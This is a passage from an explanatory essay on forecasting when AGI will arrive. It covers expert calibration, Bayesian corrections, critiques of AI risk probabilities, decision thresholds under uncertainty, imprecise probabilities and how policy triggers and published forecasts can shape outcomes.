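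Repeated misses by people who knew about the earlier ones are better evidence of bias. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, but AI could arguably do it already and certainly could by 2024. Forecasters in late 2024 and in 2025 had seen those errors and still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. If each group had fully corrected for earlier errors, the next forecast should have been about as likely to overestimate progress as to underestimate it.

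Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier set of expert forecasts with what happened and found that experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Metaculus's AGI dates moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026, and the AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 had been slower than in its scenario. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues against extrapolating one's own past revisions, because anyone with shrinking timelines who did so for long enough would predict AGI next week, regardless of what AI could do.

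A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to make a modest correction for recent surprises. She might start with even odds that experts are well calibrated or too slow to update, and judge that the run of surprises had a 30% chance if they are well calibrated and a 60% chance if they are slow. The probability that they are slow is then two thirds. If they are slow, LEAP's 15% might need to be 25%, as it would if AI progressed one and a half times as fast as the panel expected. Weighting the two figures by their probabilities gives a corrected estimate of about 22%. The estimate would be lower if the panelists had already allowed for past misses.

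## Is the resulting number reliable enough to act on?

An updated figure, such as a 22% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, is based on guesses at nearly every step, including the prior, the likelihood ratios and the choice of average. Whether it is reliable enough to act on depends on the decision. Some preparations make sense at any probability from 15% to 70%, so people can start them without knowing which expert is right.

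### The case against using such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think none of them works for these estimates.

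One way to estimate the probability is to count similar cases. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to get a reliable probability is to calculate it from a trusted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

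That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction that could support it, and records on other questions can't show who is better at judging very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would be ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

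They also object that a number makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and it can't do so by citing a probability that the forecasters can't justify.

### How much of this applies to AGI dates

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, and they accept that people can forecast AI milestones. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this forecast, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought revealed little about whether AI could replace workers. They wrote that if they believed the same forecast about AGI, they would support making a safe transition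 to it a global priority.

The argument about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AGI by 2036. The groups' forecasts run from 15% to 70%, and about a hundred suitable questions are enough to tell apart forecasters who differ by much less than that. The highest forecast is also less than five times the lowest, whereas in the XPT, a high estimate of extinction risk among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

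The rest of the objection is still reasonable. No ten-year forecast of AGI made with today's methods has resolved yet, and estimates from different reference classes range from 0.3% to 12%. The most detailed model of AI progress gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026. A forecaster therefore can't show that 22% is a better answer than 15% or 30%. "More than 5%" is much easier to defend, since nearly all the pooled expert forecasts support it.

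### Acting without a number

A government still has to decide whether to prepare for AGI if it refuses to estimate the probability. Suppose preparing would cost it 1, and it would lose 20 if AGI arrived while it was unprepared. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. A government that calls the experts unreliable and does nothing makes the same choice as one that is confident the probability is below 5%. Its reason may instead be that it doubts the preparations would work or has a better use for the money, and stating a probability would make that clear.

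Toby Ord makes a similar point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. If experts tell a mayor that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts consider that possible too. A later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists using uncertainty as an excuse for business as usual among common mistakes.

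If the risk of extinction is so hard to estimate, as one reader replied, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own view that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk any smaller.

Vague words are no safer than numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the term only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, and they cite the example to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had only said "optimistic", nobody would have noticed that they disagreed about what the word means.

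Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus and so has a stake in forecasting, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues, among other things, that stated probabilities let people check who has been consistently right about AI, which they can't do with a forecaster who only says that AGI "could come fairly soon".

### When a rough number is enough

Suppose one expert gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 45%. Being unprepared still costs 20.

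| | If the probability is 10% | If the probability is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 2 | 9 |
| Preparation that costs 1 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Preparation that costs 6 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |

If preparation costs 1, both experts should recommend it, so the government doesn't have to choose between them. If it costs 6, preparing is worthwhile only if the probability is above 6/20, or 30%, and the experts should recommend different things. The average of their forecasts is 27.5%, which makes the expected cost of doing nothing 5.5. That is slightly less than the cost of preparing, but giving the second expert a little more weight would reverse the decision.

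Better forecasts are worth paying for in this case. If the government thought each expert equally likely to be right and could find out who was right before deciding, it would face a cost of either 2 or 6. The average is 4, which saves 1.5. But if preparing late would cost 9 instead of 6, the average would be 5.5 and waiting would save nothing. Ord expects the uncertainty about AGI to last until it is too late for anything but blunt, hurried measures.

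The costs can be as uncertain as the probability. If preparation prevents only half the loss, the 5% threshold rises to 10%. Sarma and colleagues warn that preparing too much also has costs that are easy to miss. For example, regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the innovations never pursued.

An unreliable number is dangerous when the possible loss is very large. Someone who thinks the loss would be a million times the cost of preparing should prepare even if the probability is only one in a million, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Narayanan and Kapoor compare acting on such small probabilities to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe.

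The relevant deadline also depends on the plan. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book has about an 80% chance of being in time. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most people should still plan for an early arrival, when their work would make more difference. Both could be right, because the best plan depends on how likely each arrival date is and how much the plan would achieve if AI arrived then.

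### Keeping the whole range

A planner could also use the whole range from 15% to 70% instead of choosing one number from it. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. If every member favours the same action, the planner can take it.

A range of dates, unlike a range of probabilities, doesn't show how likely an event is. RAND (2025), in a report with the Centre for Future Generations, gives 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window for AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work, and adds that it could come earlier. That window is consistent with either a 50% or a 90% chance that such AI arrives within it.

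The main difficulty with imprecise probabilities is deciding what to do when the committee is split. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes someone who is offered two bets, one straight after the other, and knows about both in advance. Applied to AGI, they would be:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and win $15 if it does not.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if AGI arrives by then, and lose $10 if it does not.

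| | Expected gain at 15% | Expected gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $11.25 | −$2.50 |
| Bet B | −$6.25 | $7.50 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

The committee disagrees about whether each bet is worth taking, so refusing A and then B seems reasonable. But taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability for the event would never refuse both, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities.

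Using the midpoint of the range, 42.5%, would avoid the mistake. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't justify a precise probability, it would be odd if it justified a precise price for a bet.

Other philosophers found a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga published *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga accepted the correction, but the rule gives strange advice in other cases. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable series of decisions. But when Bradley applied the approach to climate policy, the conclusions were "largely negative", because deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

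Planners can avoid Elga's trap by judging their options together. A government might reject one measure because it is worthwhile only if AGI comes early, and another because it is worthwhile only if AGI comes late, even though adopting both would leave it better off in either case.

The range also has to exclude some probabilities. If it runs from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence can narrow it, because Bayes' rule leaves both ends where they are. If it runs from 5% to 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves it to between 17% and 80%.

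In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the three sides you haven't seen.

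Two experts who both give AGI a 20% chance might differ greatly in how much they think they don't know. One might give the evidence for AGI a weight of 0.2 and the evidence against it 0.8, leaving no room for ignorance. The other might give them 0.02 and 0.08, with the remaining 0.9 representing what they don't know. Both forecasts support the same decision today, but the second could change much more when new evidence arrives. Lohn admits that these weights are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that different ways of combining experts' weights give different results.

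### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to find the best plan for one exact probability. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The timing of each policy should depend on the evidence that matters most for it.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous capability, even if nobody is selling it yet |
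| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs or wages change, using programmes set up in advance |

They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their assumptions. Planners who assume that AGI is far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's 50% time horizon was short of the first trigger in November 2026, but on its current trend it will pass two working weeks in about May 2027.

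However, Sarma and colleagues advise against making the policy response automatic. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The meaning of a result also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. Without an automatic response, officials may ignore the trigger. A government could reduce that risk by promising to publish a review within a month, without promising a particular response.

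They also recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 whether a treaty or a research programme would alter it. But the answers are easy to misread. Countries might sign a treaty to slow AI only because AGI already looked close, so forecasters could give AGI a higher probability if there is a treaty, even if they think the treaty would delay it. Forecasters should instead compare two worlds that are the same until the treaty is signed in one of them.

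### Publishing the year of 10% probability

*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) proposes that headlines give the year when the probability of AGI reaches 10%, instead of the median year. Colbourn, who wants a global pause in AGI development, argues that a 10% chance of something that could kill everyone is already an emergency. This table gives both years for three forecasts from the first half of 2026. The LEAP dates come from the curve behind the panel's 15% estimate.

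| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | 10% year | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2029 | 2038 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2034 | 2057 |

The three forecasts' medians are up to 27 years apart, but the years when they reach 10% probability are within seven years of each other. This is partly because all the curves start near zero in 2026, which pushes their early points together. Still, all three forecasts support starting now for anyone whose preparations take a decade and are worthwhile at a 10% risk.

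The 10% threshold is arbitrary. If being unprepared costs 20 times as much as preparing, the relevant year is the one in which the probability reaches 5%. The early part of the curve is also hard to measure. In ESPAI, changing the question format doubled the median wait for a 10% chance of HLMI.

A 10% year, the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, can also mislead the public. Colbourn put it at 2026, based partly on Metaculus questions that a reader criticized for using narrow tests such as school mathematics and a video game. The year is almost over and few people would say that AGI has arrived, which is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. But Ord warns in the Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction failed. Publishing the 10%, 50% and 90% years together would make that mistake less likely.

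### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could attract investment that speeds its development, or lead governments to regulate and delay it. Nobody has measured either effect. Both are probably small for a single survey but could be large if investors and governments shared the belief that AGI is near.

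In some cases, no published number can be right. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 without new regulation and a 20% chance with it, and the government will regulate only if the published forecast is above 30%. If forecasters publish 40%, the government regulates and the true chance becomes 20%. If they publish 20%, it doesn't regulate and the true chance is 40%.

A number that already includes the response can also mislead. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of a collision is then close to zero, but people still need to deflect it. Forecasters can avoid both problems by publishing two probabilities, 40% without regulation and 20% with it, and separately estimating how likely the government is to regulate.
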